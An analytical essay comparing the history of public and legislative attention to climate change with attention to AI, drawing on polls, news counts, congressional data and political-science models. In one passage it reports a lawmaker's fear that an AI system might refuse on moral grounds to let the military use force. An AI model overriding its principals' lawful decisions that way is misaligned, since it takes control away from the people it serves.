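When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, it groups the environment, pollution and climate change into one category. In September 2026, 1% named something in that category, as in every month since April. The share was only slightly higher, at 2%, in another survey in November 2009, when news coverage was near its peak. Concern is far more common. In a Pew survey reported in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), more than half of Americans called climate change a very or moderately big problem.

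### What came before each peak

On June 23, 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the planet's warming was not a natural fluctuation. Washington was in a heat wave and much of the country was in drought. Hansen had given senators a similar warning in November 1987, but few reporters covered it. The scientific evidence had changed little in those seven months, so the weather probably accounted for much of the difference in coverage. Gallup first asked people how much they worried about global warming in May 1989, too late to measure how much the hearing had raised their concern.

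Worry about climate change rose sharply in the mid-2000s, from 26% in March 2004 to 41% in March 2007. Gallup's *Global Warming on Public's Back Burner* (2004) described the public at the start of this period as "practically dozing". Two thirds of the rise came before the release of Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, which people often credit for it. Gallup had already recorded 36% in March 2006, and the film opened that May. Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, but news reports after the storm hardly mentioned climate change, according to *Transitions in climate and energy discourse between Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy* (2015).

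The film's timing fits the rise in news coverage better. *From Silence to Whisper* (Lee, Leiserowitz, Briggs and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 6.5 million articles that five American news outlets published from 1984 to 2025. It then used an algorithm to look for dates when climate change's average share of the news shifted to a new level. The algorithm found shifts in November 2006 and January 2021. The first came six months after the film and just after a British government review of the economics of climate change. Three months later, in February 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, began publishing a major report.

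In December 2009, governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a new climate treaty, as they had planned for two years. Twelve years later, that month still had the most newspaper coverage of climate change on record, according to MeCCO's *The sobering realization that we're going completely in the wrong direction* (2021). About three weeks before the summit, someone published thousands of emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and critics accused the researchers of manipulating data. The summit ended without a binding treaty. Worry fell from 34% in March 2009 to 28% in March 2010 and 25% a year later, so the record month for news came during a decline in worry.

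Several triggers came close together in 2018 and 2019. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in Sweden in August 2018, and the IPCC published a report on 1.5 °C of warming that October. Democrats in Congress proposed a Green New Deal in February 2019, and millions joined climate marches that September. Mooney, who covered the subject for The Washington Post, adds that newsroom leaders had deliberately invested in climate reporting. But worry had already risen from 37% in March 2016 to 45% in March 2017, soon after Donald Trump took office promising to leave the Paris climate agreement.

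| Peak in coverage | Scheduled triggers | Unscheduled triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1988 | Senate hearing | Heat and drought |
| 2006–2007 | Film release, IPCC report | The film's success |
| December 2009 | Copenhagen summit | Stolen emails |
| 2018–2019 | IPCC report | School strikes, Green New Deal |
| Late 2021 | Glasgow summit | None as prominent |

Every peak in the table had a scheduled trigger, but the table exaggerates the effect of scheduled events because it lists only peaks. Governments have held a UN climate summit almost every year since 1995, and most of these summits are not in the table. Lee and colleagues found that coverage typically rises on a summit's opening day and falls back over the next 30 days. The effect was larger for recent summits, but it still isn't dependable. In November 2025, when Brazil hosted the summit and the Trump administration sent nobody, the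 five leading US newspapers published 362 articles on climate change, fewer than in any other month of that year except May. Forecasters can use scheduled events to predict when attention is likely to rise, but these events are little help in predicting by how much.

Disasters are an even less reliable guide. Lee and colleagues found no change in climate coverage when hurricanes reached the United States, probably because few hurricane stories explain the connection to climate change. Social media conversation may respond more, as the title of *Hurricanes Increase Climate Change Conversations on Twitter* (2023) indicates. Newspapers sometimes make the connection too. North American coverage rose 74% in January 2025, when wildfires burned parts of Los Angeles, although Trump's return to office that month may also have contributed. In August 2026, after months of extreme heat and drought in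 Europe, coverage in the European Union was 33% higher than a year earlier, while worldwide coverage was 2% lower.

### Does attention to climate change follow Downs's cycle?

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs published an essay on why public interest in social problems rises and fades, with the environment as his main example. Simonpoli (2023) gives a short modern account of his "issue-attention cycle", which has five stages:

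1. **Pre-problem.** A serious problem exists, and experts or the people it harms may be alarmed, but most of the public hasn't noticed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic event draws public attention, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. **Realizing the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, often from those who benefit from the way things are.
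4. **Gradual decline of intense interest.** Some people become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue competes for their attention.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets less attention, with what Downs called "spasmodic recurrences of interest", a phrase that Cahn quotes. Agencies and programs that began during the enthusiasm often survive.

The first two decades fit this account fairly well. Experts were worried in 1979, and the public discovered the problem in 1988. By July 1997 cost had become the main political objection, and the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or set no limits for developing countries. That October, 24% of Americans worried a great deal about climate change, down from 35% in 1991.

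The following decades fit Downs's account less well. He allowed for recurrences, but he expected an issue in the last stage to get less attention than at its height. Instead, public worry reached 40% in 2000, 41% in 2007 and 46% in 2020, all above the 35% that Gallup recorded in 1989. News coverage peaked 33 years after Hansen's testimony.

The baseline, the level around which attention moves between jumps, also rose. Downs expected an issue that had been through the cycle to keep more attention than it had before its discovery, but he described only one lasting gain. Lee and colleagues found two upward steps in news coverage, 14 years apart. Worry, by contrast, fell back to about 25% three times, in 1997, 2004 and 2011, and Gallup reported in 2008 that there had been no consistent increase since 1989. It settled at a higher level only after 2017 and has not fallen below 39% since.

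That higher level comes from Democrats and independents. Gallup found that the average share of Democrats worrying a great deal rose from 49% in 2009–2016 to 69% in the years since, and the share of independents rose from 29% to 45%. Among Republicans it fell from 15% to 11%, and it was 6% in 2026. Downs wrote about "the public" as a whole, but here the trend differed by party.

Forecasts that extended past patterns would have failed in both 2011 and 2021. Worry had returned to 25% three times by 2011 but did not do so after the next peak, and news coverage had stepped up twice by 2021 but did not stay up. Downs's stages, like those of Gartner's hype cycle, also have no fixed lengths or thresholds. His account gives a reason to expect some decline after a surge, but it is less useful for estimating when the decline will come or how far it will go.

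Peters and Hogwood (1985) tracked how often the US government created and reorganized agencies in different policy areas. Activity was highest during or just after the peak of public concern. This supports Downs's view that a temporary surge in concern can leave permanent institutions.

### What moved American concern from 2002 to 2010?

Worry about climate change rose by 15 points between 2004 and 2007, then fell by 13 points by 2010. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to explain such swings using 74 national surveys from January 2002 to December 2010. The surveys had 84,086 respondents in total, according to Scientific American.

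Pollsters had asked different questions at irregular intervals, so the researchers combined the results using the political scientist James Stimson's method. It tracks how each question's results change and ignores differences in level between questions. For example, if one question goes from 40% to 44% and another from 60% to 66%, both have risen by a tenth, so the combined index also rises by a tenth. This gave one measure of concern for each of 36 quarters. The researchers then estimated how concern changed with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, advocacy and "elite cues", the signals politicians give about an issue. They also accounted for the economy.

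| Factor | Estimated effect on concern |
|---|---|
| Elite cues | Among the largest: Democrats' statements in Congress raised concern, and Republicans' votes against environmental bills lowered it |
| The economy | Among the largest: concern fell when the economy was weak |
| Media coverage | Important, but coverage itself mostly followed elite cues and the economy |
| Scientific information for the public | Minimal |
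| Extreme weather | None |

The researchers concluded that political mobilization by politicians and advocacy groups matters much more than informing people about the science. But quarterly data make it hard to tell whether politicians raised concern or spoke up because voters were already concerned. The ranking is also less certain than it looks in the table, because there are only 36 observations and many possible causes.

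According to a footnote in the paper, none of the other factors remained statistically significant when the researchers added the previous quarter's concern to their model. They left that figure out of the published results, citing statistical work showing that including it can hide real effects. This is reasonable in a study of causes, but the footnote matters a great deal for forecasting. A persistence forecast, which assumes that a quantity will stay at its latest value, uses only the previous quarter's figure, and the footnote contains no evidence that tracking speeches, unemployment or news coverage would have improved on it.

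Later research conflicts with the finding that weather has no effect. Herrnstadt and Muehlegger found that Google searches for "climate change" and "global warming" rise in a state when its temperatures are extreme or it has unusually little snow. Members of Congress were also more likely to vote for environmental measures when their home states had unusual weather. Gallup noticed that worry rose by at least five points from the previous year in each of the three years when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter (2012, 2016 and 2017). This is weak evidence, though, because there are only three cases, the 2012 rise followed one of the lowest readings in the series, and the 2017 rise followed Trump's inauguration.

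Both sets of results can be right, because the local effects of weather may cancel out across the country. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 65% of people in the West said their winter had been warmer than usual, and 65% of people in the East said theirs had been colder. Weather could have changed many people's attention to climate change that year while barely changing the national average.

The economy also seems to have mattered less after 2010. Worry fell by 13 points between 2007 and 2010, as the country went through a deep recession. But it was at least 40% in 2021 and 2022, despite the pandemic and the highest inflation in four decades. The effect of elite cues is harder to judge. Worry rose in 2017 just as an administration hostile to climate policy took office, which could mean that Democrats were following their party's leaders. It could also mean that people worry more when the government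 does less than they want, as Wlezien's model of the most important problem question implies. Gallup suggests the second explanation for the high level of worry in 2026.

### What carries over to technologies?

Forecasters should allow for the possibility that attention to a technology will fade and then return. A forecaster who stopped watching climate change after its first salience date would have missed the largest peaks. Forecasters should also specify which measure of attention they are predicting, because news coverage and worry can move differently. Coverage of climate change reached a record during the Copenhagen summit while worry was falling, and it halved between 2021 and 2026 while worry stayed high.

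Widespread concern about an issue can also last for decades without voters considering it one of the country's most important problems. Judging by the climate figures, AI could stay near 1% on Gallup's list of those problems for a very long time, even though about half of Americans have been more concerned than excited about it since 2023.

Hashim draws a different lesson in *The media reckons with AGI*. He argues that journalists responded too slowly to Hansen's warning, that the public took climate change less seriously as a result, and that the press risked repeating the mistake with artificial general intelligence. Brulle and colleagues' finding that coverage mostly followed politicians and the economy gives some reason for doubt. But the investments Mooney describes show that newsrooms have some influence over the amount of coverage.

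The biggest difference between climate change and an emerging technology is that climate change has no product release. The planet warms by roughly 0.2 °C a decade, so there is no single day when people first experience a warmer climate. Public attention has therefore depended heavily on summits, reports, films and political conflict, whereas people could try ChatGPT themselves from the day it was released. Governments also announce climate summits years ahead, while a company can choose its release date in secret.

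Party politics may be another difference between climate change and AI. Brulle and colleagues studied an issue on which Democrats and Republicans in Congress had already taken opposite sides, so the politicians' speeches and votes clearly showed supporters where each party stood. In July 2026, 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy. If the parties take opposite sides on AI, average concern could stay flat while it rises among one party's voters and falls among the other's, so a forecaster should track the two groups separately.

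## Do politicians and experts take notice before the public does?

Whether politicians or the public noticed AI first depends on which measures a forecaster compares. Members of the US Congress were already discussing AI in 2017, when few voters were thinking about it. But their attention jumped only in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a public subject, and it has stayed high since. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, as McGuire notes in *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. That December, 1% of Gallup's respondents named computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

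### When legislators noticed AI

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. There were five in 2017. The number rose gradually until 2019, stayed low from 2020 to 2022, and then went from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023. It fell in 2024 and recovered to 102 in 2025. Committees usually hear several witnesses at once. If each hearing had four, Congress held four or five hearings on AI in 2022 and about 33 in 2023, which is still far too large an increase to be chance.

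AI bills in Congress increased at the same time, from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Part of that rise would have happened anyway, because 2023 was the first year of a new Congress, when members usually introduce more bills. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, up 440% from 2022, which implies about 35 the year before. Some state legislatures meet only in odd-numbered years, but that can't explain a fivefold increase.

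The table compares these figures with measures of public attention, including the news counts by Ryazanov and colleagues.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 (2022) | 131 (2023) |
| AI bills in Congress | 88 (2022) | 181 (2023) |
| AI bills in state legislatures | About 35 (2022) | 191 (2023) |
| Local officials who want AI regulated | 56% (spring 2022) | 74% (spring 2023) |
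| News articles about AI per month on 18 sites | 132 (before ChatGPT) | 842 (after ChatGPT) |
| Adults more concerned than excited about AI | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (August 2023) |
| Adults naming technology as the most important problem | Not available | 1% or less (through October 2026) |

Google searches rose in December 2022, before Congress could have organized a hearing in response to ChatGPT, so public curiosity came first. Public concern and legislators' activity both rose over the following months, and annual counts can't show which rose first. Legislators are clearly ahead of the public on Gallup's question, because public responses have not yet reached even a 3% threshold.

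Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effects by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, similar to the 14-point rise in concern among the public. Most of these officials had no special knowledge of AI, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. They seem to have reacted to the same events as the public.

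British politicians followed a similar path. The House of Lords set up a select committee on AI in 2017, but the House of Commons did not hold its first general debate on the subject until June 29, 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's launch. Matt Warman, the MP who opened the debate, called the lack of an earlier one extraordinary, according to the House of Commons' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An open letter calling for a pause in AI development had already brought the subject into Parliament that spring. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes how the MP Damian Collins used the letter to argue for stricter regulation during a debate on a data protection bill.

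By two counts, legislative attention to AI has grown steadily since 2023, without a jump like the one in American hearings that year. Stanford HAI's earlier report, *Policy and Governance* (2025), counted 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analyzed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments and found that AI's share rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026.

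Counts of mentions can understate or overstate attention. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted mentions of "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in the British Parliament but not of the abbreviation "AI", so its method would miss more remarks as the abbreviation became familiar. AI tools can also inflate counts. The Spectator's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026) reports that written questions from MPs and peers doubled in 2025, and that Commons clerks blamed AI tools. A forecaster should therefore use the share of questions that are about AI instead of the raw number.

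Campaigners can also add to the count. According to a transcript published by Westminster Brief, an MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for helping him prepare. The debate shows that the group had reached at least one MP, but it is little evidence of how many voters were interested.

### Who leads whom?

Attention can spread in three ways. Politicians or experts may take up an issue first and bring it to the public, as politicians seem to have done with climate change. Voters may notice first and press their representatives to respond. Or an outside event, such as ChatGPT's release or the resignation of an AI researcher in September 2026, may draw the attention of both groups at about the same time.

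Some evidence for the first route comes from Sweden. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that Swedish voters followed their parties' views on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s. On AI, academics seem to have taken the lead. The paper counts 74 opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023, of which academics wrote 31, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. But editors choose which articles to print, and the totals don't show which group wrote about AI first.

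Researchers use lead-lag tests to find which group's attention moves first. Suppose an analyst has weekly counts of posts about AI by the public and by members of Congress. She predicts each week's congressional count from Congress's own earlier counts. Then she adds the public's earlier counts. If the predictions improve, the public leads Congress. She repeats the test in the other direction, and may find that each group leads the other or that neither does.

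When one group takes notice before another, that doesn't prove it influenced the other. People can post about a new chatbot within hours, but a committee needs weeks to choose witnesses and find a free date for a hearing. If the chatbot's release caused both the posts and the hearing, the posts would still come first and would help to predict the hearing. The public can also appear to lead when a politician acted first, for example if people post about a hearing that a senator has announced for the following month.

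In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether the American public shaped Congress's attention to AI between January 2017 and December 2019. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He used keyword lists to find messages about innovation and the economy, about ethics, and about competition between countries.

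Schiff's first model compared the groups within the same week. When public tweeting was one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation) higher, members of Congress posted 1.49 more tweets about AI, a 22% increase on their weekly average of 6.66. Congressional tweets were 13% higher for a similar increase in New York Times coverage. Public tweets were only 2% higher when congressional tweeting was one standard deviation higher.

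The link between the public's tweets and Congress's was statistically significant for innovation (20%), but not for ethics (13%) or international competition (4%). Over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of public tweets rose only from about 5% or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress must have picked up much of their interest in AI ethics from sources other than the public, perhaps academics and advocacy groups.

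The contrast between 22% and 2% is weaker evidence of public influence than it looks. A same-week comparison can't show whose activity changed first. Congress also posted so few tweets that two or three more made a large percentage difference, while the public's 31,000 a week probably varied by a smaller percentage. The same link could therefore produce a much larger percentage in one direction than in the other. If there were no link, the chance of seeing results this strong would be almost the same in both directions, at 0.3% and 0.2%.

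His second model is more convincing because it used the previous two weeks' figures and included all three groups at once. Public attention explained 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention, and Congress had no comparable effect on the public. The public did lead Congress, but other causes, including Congress's own habits, account for about 90% of the variation.

The "public" in the study was also made up of people who used #AI in their tweets. Many of them were probably researchers, companies and marketers, so the result could equally mean that people with a professional interest in AI lead Congress's attention to it. Schiff cites a study of 100 policy topics in which the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. His own data end three years before ChatGPT's release, at a time when most voters were much less familiar with AI.

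### Why attention doesn't always produce a law

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a major policy change needs three things at once. Officials must see something as a problem, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. Specialists must have a workable proposal, usually one they have revised for years. And political conditions, such as the public mood, election results and the positions of organized interests, must favor action. Kingdon called the short period when all three coincide a policy window. If nobody connects a ready proposal to the problem before the window closes, supporters may have to wait years for another.

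Public attention mostly affects whether officials see a problem as urgent and whether politics allows a law to pass. It can't quickly produce a workable proposal. Suppose that in a given year there is a 50% chance that officials see a problem as urgent, a 50% chance that a workable proposal exists and a 20% chance that politics allows it to pass. If these are independent, the chance of a law is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5%. If a surge of attention made officials certain to see the problem as urgent, the chance would rise only to 10%. A surge would probably improve the politics as well, so the increase could be larger, but a law would still depend on having a proposal.

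Congress's record in 2023 fits this account. Members held more hearings and introduced more bills, but Hatz and colleagues write that Congress passed no comprehensive law on AI and that lack of consensus was the biggest obstacle. Two years later, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours. The harm was easy to understand, the proposal was narrow, and the House voted for it 409 to 2.

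The European Union proposed rules for AI before the public was paying much attention to it. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Officials then had to revise the draft to cover systems like ChatGPT, and the European Parliament approved the final version in March 2024.

American states have also passed many laws on AI without it becoming a leading public issue. Stanford HAI, which counts only laws whose text contains the words "artificial intelligence", found fewer than ten in 2020 and 150 in 2025. That is about one law for every eight of the more than 1,200 bills in McGuire's figure, although the two counts use different methods. States weakened or delayed some of the broader efforts. Texas removed most duties for private companies from its law before passing it, and Colorado postponed key parts of its 2024 law until mid-2026.

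Legislators may also discuss different subjects from the ones that worry voters. Chueri and Törnberg used a language model to classify what politicians proposed when they spoke about AI and work. Of the proposals, 55% were to encourage or invest in AI, 22% to regulate or restrict it, 21% to provide training, and 2% to compensate workers. Members of governing parties were more likely than opposition members to present AI as an opportunity. More speeches about AI therefore don't necessarily make restrictions more likely.

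### What congressional staff think voters want

Legislators have less reason to spend time on an issue if they think voters will ignore it. In the Punchbowl News survey, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues in the 2026 midterm elections, compared with 74% for the economy and 37% for health care. The survey ran from April 6 to 24, according to Punchbowl News' *Democratic Hill aides*.

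The sample was probably small. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) covered 85 chiefs of staff, legislative directors, communications directors and similar aides. If the April survey was about the same size, 6% would be five people, and the true share among all such staff could plausibly be from 3% to 13%. One person's answer could then account for the two-point gap between Democratic and Republican staff.

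The 94% of staff who didn't mention AI seem to have judged voters correctly. AI also ranked near the bottom in Navigator Research's May poll and was not among the leading issues in Pew Research Center's July survey. Staff may have counted complaints about data centers' electricity use under energy, which 14% named.

The survey measures what staff think voters care about, so a forecaster who looks only at the survey can miss that legislators themselves are much more worried. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that members of a House subcommittee met on April 16, during the survey period, and each described their fears about AI. One was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive data. Another feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force.

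### Can politicians mobilize voters over AI?

One explanation for AI's low salience is that politicians gain little by talking about it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They ran it in October and early November 2024.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of three statements by a fictional politician or nothing. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, he or she predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene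 and whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each statement raised or lowered these shares, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and occupation.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
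|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action but didn't make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements made people slightly less willing to sign. The statements also moved opinion toward the middle, because they mainly affected people who initially held the opposite view. Among those willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements raised the share choosing the balanced one by 3.9 and 6.1 percentage points, respectively. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have good reason to hesitate, since neither a hopeful nor an alarming message attracts enthusiastic supporters.

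The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign, and a politician trying to start a campaign over AI would more likely use a pessimistic message. The reductions were small, and stated willingness is a poor predictor of action. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

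The effects on policy views didn't last either. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups. A long campaign could still have an effect, because participants read only one short text by a politician with no party, while voters in a real campaign would hear the message many times from people they already like or dislike. The experiment also measured demand for action and willingness to sign, which are related to salience but not the same, and it didn't ask people to rank AI against other issues.

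In the follow-up survey, about a quarter of participants said they had looked for a political leader's position on AI or automation, so at least some of the public was paying attention before politicians had given them much to respond to.

### Should advocates try to raise salience?

People who want new AI policies disagree about whether public attention would help them. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that attention often makes policy worse. Once voters care strongly about an issue such as AI and jobs, they will blame AI for unemployment whatever the cause, and politicians will connect AI to the arguments they already want to make. Whether a bill passes would then depend more on inflation or anger at large companies than on what the bill does.

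Leicht's main example is the proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the construction of new data centers. He thinks AI safety campaigners helped interest them in AI, but that the two politicians fitted it into their existing case against corporate power. He considers the resulting bill incoherent, with almost no chance of passing. He recommends keeping technical questions, such as how to regulate the most advanced models, out of public debate for as long as possible, and preparing good proposals for issues that will become prominent anyway.

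The opposing view is that companies will block serious regulation unless voters force politicians to act. Leicht calls such pressure a rational response when companies refuse to compromise. Schiff describes a related worry in political science, that officials and the companies they regulate tend to settle complex issues between themselves when few voters are paying attention. Industry's share of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–2018 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while academics' share fell from 26% to 15%. These figures show that industry's access grew, but not whether companies got what they wanted.

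The 150 state laws of 2025 show that some action on AI doesn't require public pressure of the kind Gallup measures. Legislators may have been responding to widespread concern, or to a smaller number of people who cared a great deal. The argument for raising salience is more plausible for laws that would cost powerful companies a lot of money. Leicht accepts part of this argument, since he thinks large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs could never pass without public attention.

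Leicht also accepts that public attention can be effective at stopping things. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The ban's opponents ranged from Nashville musicians to people who feared human extinction. They could work together because they only had to agree to oppose the ban, and Leicht says they have since struggled to agree on what to ask for.

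McGuire also fears badly designed laws but draws a different conclusion about timing. He expects AI policy to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He argues that the longer the government waits, the more pressure will build and the more likely it is to react hastily to a crisis. Like Leicht, he wants officials to develop policy before that happens.

The disagreement over raising salience depends largely on whether companies would accept binding rules while few voters are watching, and on whether a crude law would be worse than none. Neither side has tested its view directly. Leicht relies on a few recent cases, and the experiment by Battiston and colleagues measured what people wanted politicians to do, not what politicians did. A surge of attention could raise the chance that some major AI law passes while lowering the chance that a particular proposal does, so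 a forecaster can allow for both views by estimating the two chances separately.

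## Why does attention come in jumps, and how far can they be predicted?

Attention to AI has usually risen in jumps. News coverage and congressional hearings both jumped after ChatGPT's launch, and Jacob Coxon's resignation thread in September 2026 drew far more views than earlier posts like it. Researchers have four main explanations for these jumps: issues compete for limited news space, institutions ignore problems until they no longer can, newsrooms follow one another, and people speak up only once others have. All four mechanisms also make jumps hard to predict, though a forecaster who waits until a jump has begun can do much better than one who forecasts it in advance.

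### Issues compete for limited news space

Most people learn about national problems from the news, so editors' choices affect what voters think is important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this idea, now called agenda-setting, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and measured how much coverage each issue got in the news available there. In 1972, they reported a correlation of 0.97 between coverage and voters' answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

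That figure comes from only a handful of issues, and a single comparison can't show whether editors influenced voters or the other way around. Later experiments showed that news does influence voters. In 1982, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder reported that people who watched several days of newscasts with extra stories about a problem generally came to rate that problem as more important.

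Limited space can turn this influence into jumps. Suppose a newspaper puts six stories on its front page each day. An issue that editors always rank seventh gets no front-page coverage. If it becomes slightly more newsworthy, or if a bigger story ends, it moves up to sixth and gets a sixth of the page. Readers start to think about it, and their interest gives the editors a reason to rank it higher the next day. Coverage of the issue has jumped, although the issue itself has hardly changed.

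### Institutions ignore small signals and then overreact

Legislatures can also attend to only a limited number of subjects, since a committee can hold only so many hearings a year. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that government attention to most subjects barely changes for years and then changes abruptly. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

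Their explanation is that officials receive far more information than they can act on, so they leave existing arrangements alone on most subjects, even when there are small signs of trouble. The problem grows until an accident, an election or a burst of news forces officials to look at it, and then they respond all at once to everything they had ignored. They may also overreact, because each committee sees others holding hearings and wants its own.

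Suppose a growing problem deserves one hearing in its first year and one more each year after that. A committee that responded in proportion would hold two hearings in the second year and six in the sixth. A committee that behaves as Baumgartner and Jones describe might hold none for five years and then ten in the sixth. Congress's hearings on AI roughly followed the second pattern, with five witnesses in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and fewer in 2024.

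Changes like these have "fat tails", meaning very large changes are much more common than under a bell curve. Very small changes are also more common. The table compares a bell curve with one standard fat-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). In both, the monthly change in an issue's share of attention has a standard deviation of one percentage point.

| Monthly change in attention | Bell curve | Fat-tailed curve |
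|---|---|---|
| Less than half a point | 38% of months | 55% of months |
| Five points or more | Once in 145,000 years | Once in 26 years |

A forecaster who assumes that monthly changes in attention follow a bell curve will treat jumps as practically impossible. Measuring the usual monthly change during a quiet period makes this mistake worse, because the quiet period contains no jumps.

Congress also reacts disproportionately to news. *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2017) compared news coverage with congressional hearings. It found that an additional story about an issue had a larger effect on Congress's attention during a media storm, an intense burst of coverage, than at an ordinary time. Extrapolating from the effect of ordinary coverage would therefore underestimate the effect of a surge.

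### Newsrooms follow one another

Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave defined a media storm in 2014 as a sudden surge in coverage of one item that keeps attention high for a sustained time. To find storms in front-page news, they looked for coverage that rose by at least 150%, took up at least 20% of front-page stories and lasted at least a week. In a newspaper with 42 front-page stories a week, a subject that went from three stories (7%) to nine (21%) would meet the first two conditions. The average storm in The New York Times lasted 16 days. Each storm takes up so much of the front page that only a few can happen at a time.

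Storms occur partly because editors lower their threshold for related stories, as *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) explains. After a fatal crash involving a driverless car, for example, editors might report a minor collision that they would have ignored a week earlier. Readers could then think that collisions were becoming more common. Reporters who rush to an event may also stay to investigate, as they did after Hurricane Katrina, and what they find becomes further news.

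Another cause is imitation. An editor who sees a story leading other newspapers has good reason to cover it too, because her readers will expect it and her rivals may know something she doesn't. Bradner made this point when he compared the journalists who discovered the internet in 1993 to penguins jumping off an ice floe. The typical American media storm in *When it Rains, it Pours* involved about 75 news outlets. Coverage usually peaked within a few days and continued for at least two weeks, though it built up more gradually before expected events such as a trial verdict.

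Similar events can receive very different amounts of coverage. Boydstun and three other researchers tried to find out why in work published in 2026, which UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes. They compared 43 storms with 43 similar events that had not become storms, and rated each event on three ingredients, which they named after the things a fire needs:

- **Heat** is how newsworthy the event is, including whether there are pictures or video.
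- **Fuel** is how closely it connects with things people already know and argue about.
- **Oxygen** is the space available in the news, plus attention from politicians, activists and social media.

Every storm rated high on all three, and every event that didn't become a storm was weak on at least one.

This result is of limited use for forecasting because the researchers rated the events after they knew which had become storms, and some of what they counted as oxygen, such as politicians' comments, can result from heavy coverage. They don't present the three ingredients as a predictive model, and they conclude that storms are largely unpredictable. The killing of Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black 17-year-old, shows how easily a story can be missed. A neighborhood watch volunteer shot him in Florida on February 26, 2012, but the national media didn't cover the case widely until mid-March.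 By then his family had hired a persistent lawyer, and people had spread the story on Facebook and Twitter.

Fuel is probably the easiest of the three to observe in advance. For example, polls had shown majority opposition to data centers for months before Coxon resigned. But fuel can be present for years without a jump in attention.

### People speak up once enough others have

People often hesitate to voice an embarrassing or unpopular worry until others have done so. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she joins in. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he also meant the model to apply to strikes, voting, and the spread of rumors and new technologies.

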